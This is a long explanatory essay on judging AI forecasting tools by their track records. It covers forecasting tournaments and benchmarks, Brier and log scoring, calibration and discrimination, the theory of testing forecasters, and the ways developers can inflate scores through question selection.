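# Forecasting Track Records as Evidence That an AI Tool Can Be Trusted

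## What a forecasting record is and what it is used to show

A forecasting record is a set of dated probability forecasts, their outcomes, and the scores computed from them. Developers of AI tools that answer questions about the world now publish such records and offer them to customers as evidence that the tools' answers are accurate. A newsroom that wants to quote a tool's probability of a ceasefire, or a public agency that wants to use that probability in its planning, has to decide how far the record justifies trusting the tool.

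The practice of scoring political judgement goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, as the columnist Tim Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). In the 1980s Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about where the Cold War was going. He collected checkable predictions from a growing number of experts and reported in 2005 that they had done barely better than chance. Some people do much better. Superforecasters are people whom the organisation Good Judgment selected for top accuracy in its forecasting tournaments. The online forecasting platform Metaculus has a similar group, its Pro forecasters, whom it pays to forecast as a human benchmark. It picks them for a strong record on the platform and a history of explaining their reasoning clearly. Most claims about how good an AI forecaster is are based on a comparison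 with one of these two groups.

### One question from start to finish

On March 4, 2026, the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut it out of government contracts. Metaculus then asked its users whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026.

What counts as a Yes depends on the question's resolution criteria (the written rules for deciding the outcome), not just its title. The government had excluded Anthropic under two statutes, one for the Defense Department and one for federal agencies in general, and Anthropic was challenging the exclusions in two different courts. The answer was No only if neither exclusion was in force on the day, so if a judge blocked only one, the answer was still Yes.

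In *Anthropic vs USG*, a guest forecaster whom Metaculus was paying to compete against its community used a model to simulate the possible rulings, appeals and deals 200,000 times. The resulting forecast, dated March 12, 2026, was 43%, compared with the Metaculus community's 50%. An earlier version of the model had produced 14% because the forecaster had wrongly assumed that either court could rule on both statutes. A scorer can tell only from the dates which of the forecaster's two numbers to use.

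The question resolved Yes, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with Yes as 1 and No as 0, and lower scores are better. The 43% forecast gets (0.43 − 1)², or about 0.32. The community's 50% gets 0.25, and the abandoned 14% would have got 0.74.

The 43% forecast may still have been a good one. Events that deserve a 43% probability happen 43 times in 100, so one outcome isn't enough to distinguish a good forecaster from an unlucky or careless one. That takes scores from many forecasts. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that they needed around 50 days of forecasts on hundreds of questions to estimate a model's accuracy reliably.

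The score also covers only the question as written. The same guest forecaster put 91% on Anthropic remaining shut out in practice even if the designation fell, reasoning that agency heads were unlikely to defy the White House. That was arguably the more useful forecast, but the Metaculus question did not test it. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, has its own public question on whether the designation will be formally vacated before May 21, 2027. A preliminary injunction does not count for that question, whereas injunctions against both exclusions would have resolved the Metaculus question as No.

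*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), gives a general form for forecasts. A question specifies a target event Z, a rule for deciding whether it happened, and a date τ on which the rule applies. At some earlier time t, the forecaster reports P(Z = 1 | I_t), the probability of the event given I_t, the information available before t. Much of the value of a forecasting record depends on somebody having enforced the condition t < τ.

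### Why forecasts appeal as evidence

A language model's training text may include the questions and answers of any published test, so a high score can reflect memorization. The outcome of a future event cannot be in the training data, which Bastani and colleagues give as a main reason for testing models on forecasts. This protection is lost in a backtest, where the developer tests the tool on questions that are already settled and tries to keep later information from it.

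Forecasts can also be scored without relying on the grader's taste. Many chatbot tests depend on a person or another model to rate the answers, and an answer can get a higher rating just because it is fluent. Harford observes that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, but a forecast's score doesn't depend on the explanation given with it. Some human judgement remains, since people write the criteria for resolving each question and apply them, and Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 bot tournament.

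Forecasting errors can also be counted. A thousand scored forecasts give a number that a rival or a sceptic can recompute, whereas a user who has asked a chatbot many questions about politics usually has only an impression of how often it was wrong.

The people who run forecasting tests say that they measure more than accuracy. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) presents forecasting as a test of real reasoning, covering information retrieval, modelling of the world and judgement under uncertainty, while Bastani and colleagues consider it a valuable proxy for general intelligence. These claims may be right, but with them a tool's record on certain questions starts to serve as a reason for trusting it on others.

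### The three inferences

Someone who buys or quotes a tool because of its forecasting record infers that the published score is correct, that the score reflects skill, and that the tool will show that skill on future questions they care about.

A forecasting record can be accurate without reflecting skill or being repeatable. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a founder he met at a conference in the summer of 2026, who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Account statements could show whether the figure is correct, and Alexander believes it. Whether it reflects skill depends on facts the figure leaves out, such as how many bets produced the gain and how many other people ran similar bots and lost their $35. When Alexander asked whether he could multiply his money by as much again, the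 founder said no, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi, his AI had already taken it, and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

A score can be accurate and reflect real skill, yet still be a poor guide to the next seven months. The inference from a past score to future performance can fail for several reasons. The score itself is wrong if a forecast was made after the news was out or a question was quietly dropped. A tool can have a correct score but little skill if it repeats the market's price or was the luckiest of fifty entries. Even real skill may not carry over when the developer swaps in a new model or a customer asks about the 2040s.

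### What an "AI forecaster" consists of

The name on a leaderboard usually refers to a system that combines a model, a prompt and a scaffold. The model might be one of OpenAI's GPT series. The prompt is the set of written instructions that the model receives with the question. The scaffold is the software around the model that searches for information, runs the model several times and combines its answers.

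Xu and colleagues describe the forecasting system as a loop that starts with the question and the available information. At each step the model picks an action, such as a search, a calculation or a handover to another model. The software carries out the action and adds the result to what the model sees next. After one or more steps, a final component called the readout turns the accumulated material into a probability. The simplest case is a chatbot asked directly for a probability, which has one step and no possible action except answering.

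The in-house bots that Metaculus runs for comparison are relatively simple. Each searches the internet and gives the model a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt contains instructions to state the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and a short scenario for each answer, along with a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly. The bot does this five times and submits a combination of the forecasts. The system from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, is more elaborate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes its pipeline, which generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models then forecast, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final number.

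These choices matter a good deal. Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. When Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, with the same prompt, the higher setting scored better in all eight pairs. A score reported for "GPT-5.1" is therefore incomplete without a description of the rest of the system. That system may also change during a tournament. Metaculus kept its own bots fixed, but outside entrants in its tournament could change their models and prompts mid-season.

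The customer sees little of how a forecast is made. Alexander asked FutureSearch's tool how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A tool from Preseen, another forecasting company, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake, and their forecasts can't be scored before 2040. Until then, the buyer can judge the tools only by their records on other questions.

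### Where the records come from

ForecastBench is a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. When Bastani and colleagues relaunched it, they described fortnightly rounds of 500 yes-or-no questions, split into two halves that count equally. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data series, for example whether a swimmer will still hold a world record next month or whether a measure of expected inflation will have risen in a year. The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, for example whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

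The Forecasting Research Institute keeps two leaderboards: Baseline, where models work without tools or extra software, and Tournament, where entrants may use any method. For market questions, Tournament entrants also receive the shown price, meaning the market's or crowd's current probability, which a model can copy. New entries appear on either board after 50 days. Because entrants join at different times and answer different questions, the institute applies a difficulty adjustment, a statistical correction meant to make their scores comparable. The comparison with superforecasters depends heavily on this adjustment because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The research group Epoch AI republishes the results on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

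FutureEval, Metaculus's programme for testing AI, includes a model leaderboard and bot tournaments for outside developers. The leaderboard ranks the major models on a fixed prompt across most open Metaculus questions. According to Metaculus's summer announcement (2026), the main tournament runs three times a year with 300 to 500 questions and $50,000 in prizes, and a smaller series called MiniBench runs every two weeks on about 60 questions that software writes and resolves. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donate credits that help entrants pay for models, so companies whose models appear in the rankings also subsidise the contest.

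The Pro benchmark is the most carefully controlled part. In spring 2026, Metaculus drew a random sample from each week's upcoming bot questions and gave it to ten Pros, who had three days per question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots had only the last 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' forecasts or comments. Metaculus then compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of ten bots, chosen by their results on the questions the Pros did not answer. This matters because bots chosen for doing well on the shared questions would have looked better than they were.

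The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to everyone, with people and bots on one leaderboard. Metaculus (2026) releases new topical questions each week. The autumn 2026 season runs from August 28 to January 1 and offers $5,000 in prizes, which bots cannot win. Alexander counts only about fifty questions in a season and warns that luck plays a large part in any such contest.

Live trading differs from all of these because traders choose their own questions and their record is measured in profit. On markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, they buy contracts that typically pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 43 cents implies a probability of about 43%. They bet where they think the price is wrong and skip the rest. To profit, they must risk money and be right where the market is wrong, but trading quickly and often also helps. Some bots make fortunes without clearly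 beating the best humans, which Alexander explains partly by their ability to bet on hundreds of markets a week. Some developers publish both accuracy scores and evidence of profitability. Lightning Rod's *Foresight-32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions* combines Brier scores with simple betting rules, one of which prohibits a bet when the model's measured calibration error exceeds 10%.

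### Where AI forecasters stood in late 2026

By late 2026, the best specialised AI forecasters were about as good as the best humans on standard questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the Pro team led the bot team by 0.26 points per question, far too small a gap to show which was better. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised tools.

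Developers and the press both use such results. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026), published on the company's own blog, cites ForecastBench, to which xAI and Google DeepMind have submitted systems. Hindustan Times covered the Cup win in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), and The Economist covered it too. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) goes further by printing probabilities from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of human experts. It dates each probability and still shows annulled questions.

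Many of the people who interpret these records have a stake in them. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who discloses that he works with Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he has changed his mind and now thinks machines are close to top human performance. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It reports that language models have not equalled its superforecasters in its client work, though it concedes that the sample is small.

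## Choosing a score that rewards honest probabilities

Developers tune their tools to whatever score a tournament or customer uses. If a tool can improve its score by publishing something other than its best estimate, readers can no longer take its probabilities at face value. A proper scoring rule removes that incentive, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its best estimate.

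### The Brier and log scores

The Brier score is proper, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that an event has probability q and the forecaster reports p. With probability q the event happens and the forecast costs (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it does not happen and the forecast costs p². The expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which measures how uncertain the event is and peaks at 0.25 for a coin toss. The other term, (p − q)², is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only if p equals q.

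Suppose a tool gives an event a 90% chance, but its developer makes it publish 70% because a confident miss would look bad. Under squared-error scoring, publishing 90% has an expected loss of 0.09, and publishing 70% raises it by 0.04, to 0.13. In the one case in ten where the event doesn't happen, hedging lowers the loss from 0.81 to 0.49. In each of the other nine, it raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.09, so the total loss over ten cases is higher with hedging.

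The log score is also proper. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not. Negating it gives a loss, where lower is better, as with the Brier score. The expected loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = q. With natural logarithms, the tool that puts the event at 90% has an expected loss of 0.33 if it reports 90% and 0.44 if it reports 70%.

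The two scores differ mainly in how they treat confident errors:

| Probability given to what happened | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

The Brier loss cannot exceed 1, so a tool that gave 1% to an event that happened would have scored only slightly worse if it had given 0.1%. The log loss has no maximum, and a single forecast of 0% for an event that happens makes the average infinite. Platforms therefore limit how extreme a forecast can be. On Metaculus' baseline score, as Wilson describes it, a forecast of 50% gets 0, the best possible score is 100 and the worst is −897. Those figures match a log score with forecasts held between 0.1% and 99.9%, where one wrong forecast at the limit cancels the points from about nine correct ones.

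Metaculus ranks its tournament bots by peer score, which compares a bot's forecast with the geometric mean of the other forecasts on the same question (Metaculus, *What AI forecasting strategy works best*). A bot cannot change the other forecasts by altering its own, so it still gets the best expected score by reporting honestly. This incentive is weaker in a contest that rewards only the winner, because a gamble can improve a bot's chance of coming first.

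### Measures that a developer can game

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the tool was on the right side of 50%. It is easy to understand, but it ignores how confident each forecast is. Li, Li and Cong (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 make the same yes-or-no prediction with very different confidence. A developer could therefore change every forecast slightly above 50% to 99% without affecting the tool's accuracy. A tool can also get high accuracy on rare events with no skill. If 5% of the events in a set happen, a tool that always answers No is 95% accurate. Paleka and colleagues accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure.

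Average absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome, resembles the Brier score but rewards overconfidence. Forecasters can minimize their expected error by rounding every probability to 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. For example, if an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecast of 60% has an expected error of 0.48, while a forecast of 100% has an expected error of 0.40.

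Verbal forecasts are even easier to game. If a chatbot writes that there is "a real possibility" of a ceasefire by June, its developer can claim success if the ceasefire happens and suitable caution if it doesn't. Scoring the sentence requires assigning it a probability, and the score depends on which one the scorer chooses. If the ceasefire happens, reading the phrase as 30% gives a Brier loss of 0.49, while reading it as 60% gives 0.16. To prevent this, the tool itself has to state a probability before the outcome is known.

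### Hedging and justified caution

A developer may have a good reason to publish a less extreme number than its model produced. Suppose the model outputs 99.5%, but in 3% of such cases it has misread the question or relied on old news, and the event then has only a 50% chance of happening. The overall chance of the event is 0.97 × 0.995 + 0.03 × 0.5, or about 98%. Hedging means publishing a number that differs from the forecaster's best estimate. Publishing 98% is not hedging, because it is the developer's best estimate after allowing for the model's mistakes.

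Running the model several times does not necessarily remove such mistakes. *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers* quotes one entrant whose bot had several supposedly independent predictors that all made the same silly assumption about a question's resolution criteria. Another entrant's bot started every forecast from the historical frequency of similar events and put a hard limit on how far the model could move the forecast from there.

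The crudest adjustment is a cap, such as keeping every forecast between 3% and 97%. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* covered 39 developers from the autumn 2025 tournament, 29 of whom had won prizes. Among the winners, capping correlated with better results (correlation 0.48). This makes sense under log-based scoring, where one confident mistake can cancel months of small gains.

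Metaculus did not replicate the finding in spring 2026, when the correlation between capping and score was −0.03 across 41 bots. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the autumn correlation covers only prize winners. Bots that used code to push their forecasts further towards 0% or 100% tended to do worse in spring, with a correlation of −0.30. However, none of the 33 features Metaculus tested was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The surveys therefore give only weak evidence for capping in general, and the case for capping a particular tool's forecasts depends on whether that tool is overconfident.

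A customer can check from the record whether a cap on a tool's forecasts is justified. If the tool caps its forecasts at 95% and the events at the cap happen about 95% of the time, the cap is justified. If they happen 99.5% of the time, the developer is discarding information. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for reporting 95% when the true probability is 99.5% is 0.002, the same as for reporting 99.5% when it is 95%. Under the log score, the expected penalty is 0.035 for the needless caution and 0.071 for the overconfidence, so a developer who is unsure of the true probability has more reason to cap. Paleka and colleagues also show, in a simple model, that capping improves the expected log score whenever a constant share of questions is resolved wrongly.

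### Calibration and discrimination

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. The scorer first sorts the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Then

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty.

Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and how often its events happened, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between how often each group's events happened and the overall frequency b, averaged in the same way. Discrimination is high if the tool has separated events that happen from events that do not. Base-rate uncertainty is b(1 − b), which is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

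Li and colleagues applied this split to Anthropic's Claude Opus on about 1,500 Polymarket questions that resolved after mid-2025. The model saw only the question and could not search, so the results are weak evidence about a full forecasting tool. Its calibration error was 0.012, its discrimination 0.034 and the base-rate uncertainty 0.215, which gives a Brier score of 0.193. That is about a tenth better than the 0.215 a forecaster would have scored by giving the overall frequency for every question, with no calibration error and no discrimination. Perfect calibration would have improved Opus's score only to 0.181, so most of the room for improvement was in discrimination.

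The same study shows how a raw Brier score can mislead. On questions from before 2025, whose answers the model could have seen in training, Opus had a worse Brier score of 0.207, even though its discrimination was better, at 0.048. The calibration error was higher on the older questions, and the outcomes were more evenly mixed, which added 0.018 to the base-rate uncertainty. A reader who saw only the two totals might conclude that the model was better at telling new events apart, when it was worse. (Li and colleagues call discrimination "resolution", following Murphy. The word has nothing to do there with the official decision on a question.)

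Poor calibration is strong evidence against a forecaster, while good calibration is much weaker evidence in a forecaster's favour. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes an example of poor calibration from Tetlock, who found that optimistic pundits gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, while pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time.

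Two forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated even though one is much more useful. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where rainy and dry days strictly alternate. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of those days, and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A forecaster who says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one is also perfectly calibrated, and scores 0. Foster and Vohra add a third forecaster, who says 90% before each rainy day and 10% before each dry one. This forecaster is not calibrated, because it rains on all of the 90% days, but the forecasts are far more useful than a constant 50% and score 0.01.

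Paleka and colleagues give a less artificial example. Suppose 100 cardinals are candidates for pope, and a benchmark has a question on whether each will be elected. A forecaster who gives everyone 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one of the 100 is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster's calibration looks worse, because one of the five 10% forecasts comes true, or 20%, and none of the 0.5% forecasts do.

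In Murphy's split, the informed forecaster's calibration error adds about 0.0005 to the Brier score and discrimination subtracts 0.0019, so the score falls from 0.0099 to 0.0085. The log loss falls much further, from 0.056 to 0.032. A developer who advertised only calibration would have to prefer the forecaster who knew nothing about the candidates, because that forecaster has the lower calibration error.

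One remedy is to check calibration within subsets of the record. In the alternating weather, the constant 50% fails when odd and even days are checked separately. Foster and Vohra then consider a pattern of two dry days followed by two wet ones. Here a constant 50% passes on both odd and even days but fails on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. For an AI tool, the equivalent is to check calibration by topic, time left until the deadline and type of question. These checks will catch many weak forecasters, but no fixed list of them can prove that a forecaster knows anything.

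### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and an opponent, Nature, who chooses the outcomes. If the forecaster is not allowed to randomize, Nature can make the forecasts miscalibrated. For example, it can make the day dry whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50% or more, and wet whenever it is lower.

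A forecaster who randomizes can escape this, provided that Nature has to choose each outcome without seeing the random draw. Foster and Vohra give a short proof:

1. Allow only the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. Nature's gain in the game is the forecaster's calibration error.
2. Suppose that Nature had to announce its strategy in advance, including any randomizing of its own. The forecaster could then calculate the probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted value. Over a long enough run, its expected calibration error would be at most 1/k.
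3. By the minimax theorem for such games, the forecaster can guarantee the same result without the announcement, by choosing among its strategies at random in the right proportions.

So a method exists that is almost certain to end up calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days. It uses only past outcomes and its own past forecasts, with no meteorology. But Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that the error of such randomized methods in general shrinks no faster than 1/√T over T forecasts. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many forecasts.

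A more sophisticated test does not solve the problem. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result to any test that reaches its verdict after a finite number of forecasts, uses only the forecasts and the outcomes, and has at least a 1 − ε probability of passing a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever process generates the outcomes. A forecaster who knows nothing about the process can also pass such a test with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of outcomes, provided the forecaster knows the test, can randomize, and learns each outcome before making the next forecast.

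The second condition forces the tester to be lenient, because a tester who has no idea how the world behaves must still not fail a truthful forecaster. In the extreme case, when the verdict comes after one forecast, the tester has little choice but to pass everyone. According to Foster and Vohra, keeping the test secret does not help, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests, which is itself a test of the same kind.

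These proofs show that such a method exists, but there are reasons to doubt that anyone could use one to fake a commercial record. The method may need enormous computing power. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, a task whose difficulty many encryption schemes rely on. Real tournaments also have hundreds of questions open at once, so a tool must make many forecasts before it learns how the earlier ones turned out. Even so, passing a test of this kind does not establish that a forecaster has knowledge.

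Some tests of a single forecaster are exceptions to the result. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that these tests must use predictions contingent on data that nobody has yet observed, such as the chance of rain on Friday if Thursday turns out dry. A published record normally has no such predictions. A customer with access to the tool could in principle ask for some, more easily than from a human expert, but the theory requires far more than anyone would collect.

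The single-forecaster test still fails with a proper scoring rule. Foster and Vohra note that the lowest achievable average log loss is the entropy of the process, which is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows every true probability. The tester would already have to know the entropy to tell from the score alone whether a forecaster had reached that limit. An average log loss of 0.5 could be excellent for one set of questions and poor for another.

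### Why comparing forecasters helps

*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that the situation changes when there are two forecasters and one of them knows the true probabilities. The paper's test multiplies the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened, and picks the forecaster with the larger product. This is the same as picking the better total log score, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

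Suppose that unemployment has a 40% chance of rising each month, and an informed forecaster says 40% while an uninformed one says 30%. The informed forecaster's expected log score is about 0.023 higher per month. With average luck, the product of the probabilities that the informed forecaster gave to the actual outcomes is about ten times the other's after 100 months, and about 90 times after 200. The informed forecaster does not have to win every month, and the tester needs no prior knowledge of unemployment. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that the test reaches any desired precision within a fixed finite time. An uninformed forecaster can pass it only by staying close to the true probabilities in nearly every period.

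*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) uses calibration instead. It checks each combination of forecasts separately, such as all the months in which one forecaster gave a 40% chance that unemployment would rise and the other gave 30%. Unemployment cannot have risen in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if the disagreement keeps recurring, at least one forecaster fails. A forecaster who knows the true process is certain to pass. One who does not will fail unless that process belongs to a set that is small in a topological sense, which does not mean it is improbable.

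The tests are weaker if none of the forecasters knows the truth. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test still picks a winner, who may just be the less ignorant of the two. Under Feinberg and Stewart's stricter version, two ignorant forecasters can hardly ever both pass, but a forecaster who knows the truth sometimes fails. This version also assumes that the forecasters do not coordinate their random choices. If they do, they can act as one forecaster and the original problem returns. Foster and Vohra point out that it also returns if one forecaster knows both the other's method and how the tester will compare them.

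Nobody in a real tournament knows the true probabilities, so none of these theorems applies exactly. They are still a good reason to prefer comparing the tool with another forecaster on the same questions over relying on a certificate of calibration. The comparison is most informative if the other forecaster is strong and independent of the tool.

### Which scores to ask for

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, since each can miss something important.

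The Brier score almost ignores errors about rare events. Suppose a flood has a chance of 1 in 1,000 and a tool forecasts 1 in 100. This tenfold error adds an expected 0.00008 to the Brier score, less than the 0.0001 added by forecasting 51% for a coin toss. The log score penalizes the flood error more than 30 times as heavily as the coin-toss error. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions about events with a 50% base rate and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A tool that predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the 50% questions gets a Brier score of about 0.125. A tool that has no skill on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions gets a better score, about 0.10. A public agency that plans for floods should give the log score more weight than a newsroom does if the newsroom mostly quotes probabilities between 20% and 80%.

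A few questions can dominate the log score. One typing error or wrongly resolved question can outweigh dozens of good forecasts, so the developer should state the limit it placed on extreme forecasts and show the worst misses individually.

When the scores disagree, the customer should look at the individual forecasts. Suppose two tools answer the same 100 questions, and each favours the right outcome on 98 of them. The first always gives its favoured outcome 99.9%, and the second always gives it 95%. The first tool has a slightly better Brier score, 0.0200 against 0.0205, but a clearly worse log loss, 0.139 against 0.110. The scores differ because of calibration, since outcomes to which the first tool gave a 0.1% chance happened twice in 100 questions.

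To make this check, a customer needs the probability and outcome for every question, as well as the averages. With those it can recompute both scores, count the forecasts behind each point on the calibration chart, and split the Brier score into its parts. It can also calculate what a constant forecast of the base rate would have scored. In the study by Li and colleagues, the smallest model, Qwen 7B, had a Brier score of 0.234 on the newer questions, worse than the constant forecast's 0.216.

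## Fixing the set of questions

A forecasting score depends on the questions as well as the forecasts. Suppose Tool A answers questions about rare events, such as whether a particular minister will resign this month. Each event has a 5% chance, and the tool forecasts 5% every time. Its expected Brier score is 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05², or 0.0475. Tool B answers questions such as which of two evenly matched parties will win a seat, where anyone without special information would give each party a 50% chance. It gives one party an 80% chance each time, and that party wins 80% of the time, so its expected score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16.

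Tool A looks far better, with less than a third of Tool B's loss. Yet anyone who knew how often ministers resign could have made Tool A's forecasts. Someone who knew only the base rate for Tool B's questions would have said 50% and scored 0.25, so Tool B removed 36% of the baseline error. A skill score puts this in one number:

skill score = 1 − (tool's Brier score ÷ reference forecaster's Brier score).

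With the base rate as the reference, Tool A gets 0 and Tool B gets 0.36.

In real data, too, scores vary more between questions than between tools. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested several AI forecasters on ForecastBench questions and attributes 62% of the variance in performance to question difficulty. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. That study had only seven models, too few to estimate the model's share precisely. Even so, a developer who can choose the questions could clearly improve a tool's score a lot.

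### Improving a score by choosing questions

The easiest way for a tool to improve its average score is to add questions whose outcomes are nearly certain. If Tool B adds an equal number of Tool A's questions to its own and gives each a 5% probability, its average falls from 0.16 to 0.10 even though its forecasting is no better.

Skipping hard questions has the same effect. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if the forecaster knows that probability exactly. Tool B's average is 0.16, or 0.2 × 0.8, so this applies to questions with true probabilities between 20% and 80%. For example, if an event had a 30% chance and Tool B forecast exactly 30%, its expected score on that question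 would be 0.21. A forecast between 40% and 60% would worsen its average whatever the outcome. A developer who wants a low average therefore has a reason to make the tool decline uncertain questions, which are often the ones that users most want answered.

A developer can also wait for the outcomes and then drop a topic. Suppose Tool B answers 20 questions on each of five topics and is equally good at all of them. By luck alone, its worst topic will have an average score of about 0.22. Dropping that topic improves the tool's expected score from 0.16 to 0.144. The developer may sincerely believe that the tool was never meant for the topic it did badly on, so the only reliable protection is a list of topics written before the outcomes.

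Near-duplicates are harder to spot. Suppose Tool B has answered 100 questions and the developer adds 100 rewordings of one new question, about an event with a 2% chance of happening. There is a 98% chance that the event doesn't happen, in which case the average score halves from 0.16 to 0.08. The record then lists 200 questions but covers only 101 separate events.

Repetition can also occur without any intent to mislead. WorldMonitor, which publishes a scorecard of its own AI forecasts, reported in an October 2026 correction that its scorer had counted some of them twice. ForecastBench deliberately asks the same dataset question for several dates, so the 200 dataset questions in Murphy's sample produced 591 scored outcomes. Those outcomes provide less information than outcomes from 591 unrelated questions would. To account for this problem, Metaculus gives lower weights to questions that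 are highly correlated with others in a tournament, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

### A common list, minimum coverage and default values

The most direct remedy is for someone other than the developer to fix a list of questions before anyone forecasts, and for every tool to answer all of them. ForecastBench draws its questions at random from a larger bank (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Near-certain questions on a common list improve every tool's average, but they give no tool an advantage over another that answers them equally well.

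A common list of questions is hard to maintain. New tools arrive after the old questions have resolved, and existing tools crash or miss a deadline. The organiser then has to decide how many questions a tool must answer and how to handle the missing answers.

Metaculus says that when it redesigned its rankings, it first ranked people by their average peer score, and the apparent winners were lucky forecasters who had answered fewer than five questions. It then required at least 30 questions, but the top places went to people who had answered between 30 and 40, and moving the threshold only changed which group benefited. The final rule has no threshold. If a forecaster has answered fewer than 40 questions, Metaculus adds imaginary questions with a score of zero until the total reaches 40, so an average of +30 on ten questions becomes +7.5. Beyond 40 questions, forecasters again have an incentive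 to avoid questions that would lower their average, and Metaculus acknowledges that strategic users may do so.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's published data and code, reports that the benchmark requires answers to 95% of the questions and fills each gap with a forecast of 50%. Each gap therefore receives a Brier penalty of 0.25. A tool that reports the true probability has an expected penalty of at most 0.25 on any question, so skipping questions cannot lower it.

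But the score then mixes forecasting ability with reliability. Murphy tested whether an agent forecasts better if it keeps a running summary of its evidence and its current probability. With one model, Kimi K2.5, the agent answered 6.2% of market questions without the summary and 82.4% with it. Because failed runs counted as 50%, the summary seemed to produce a large gain in accuracy, much of which could have come from finishing more runs. Murphy left the result out for that reason. A customer may well care about failed runs, but should see them reported separately.

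A more generous default can instead reward forecasters for joining late. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a tournament in which forecasters who joined a question late received the median score for the days they had missed. This is fair to a typical latecomer, but anyone who expects to do worse than the median can improve their score by waiting.

### Averages and sums of peer scores

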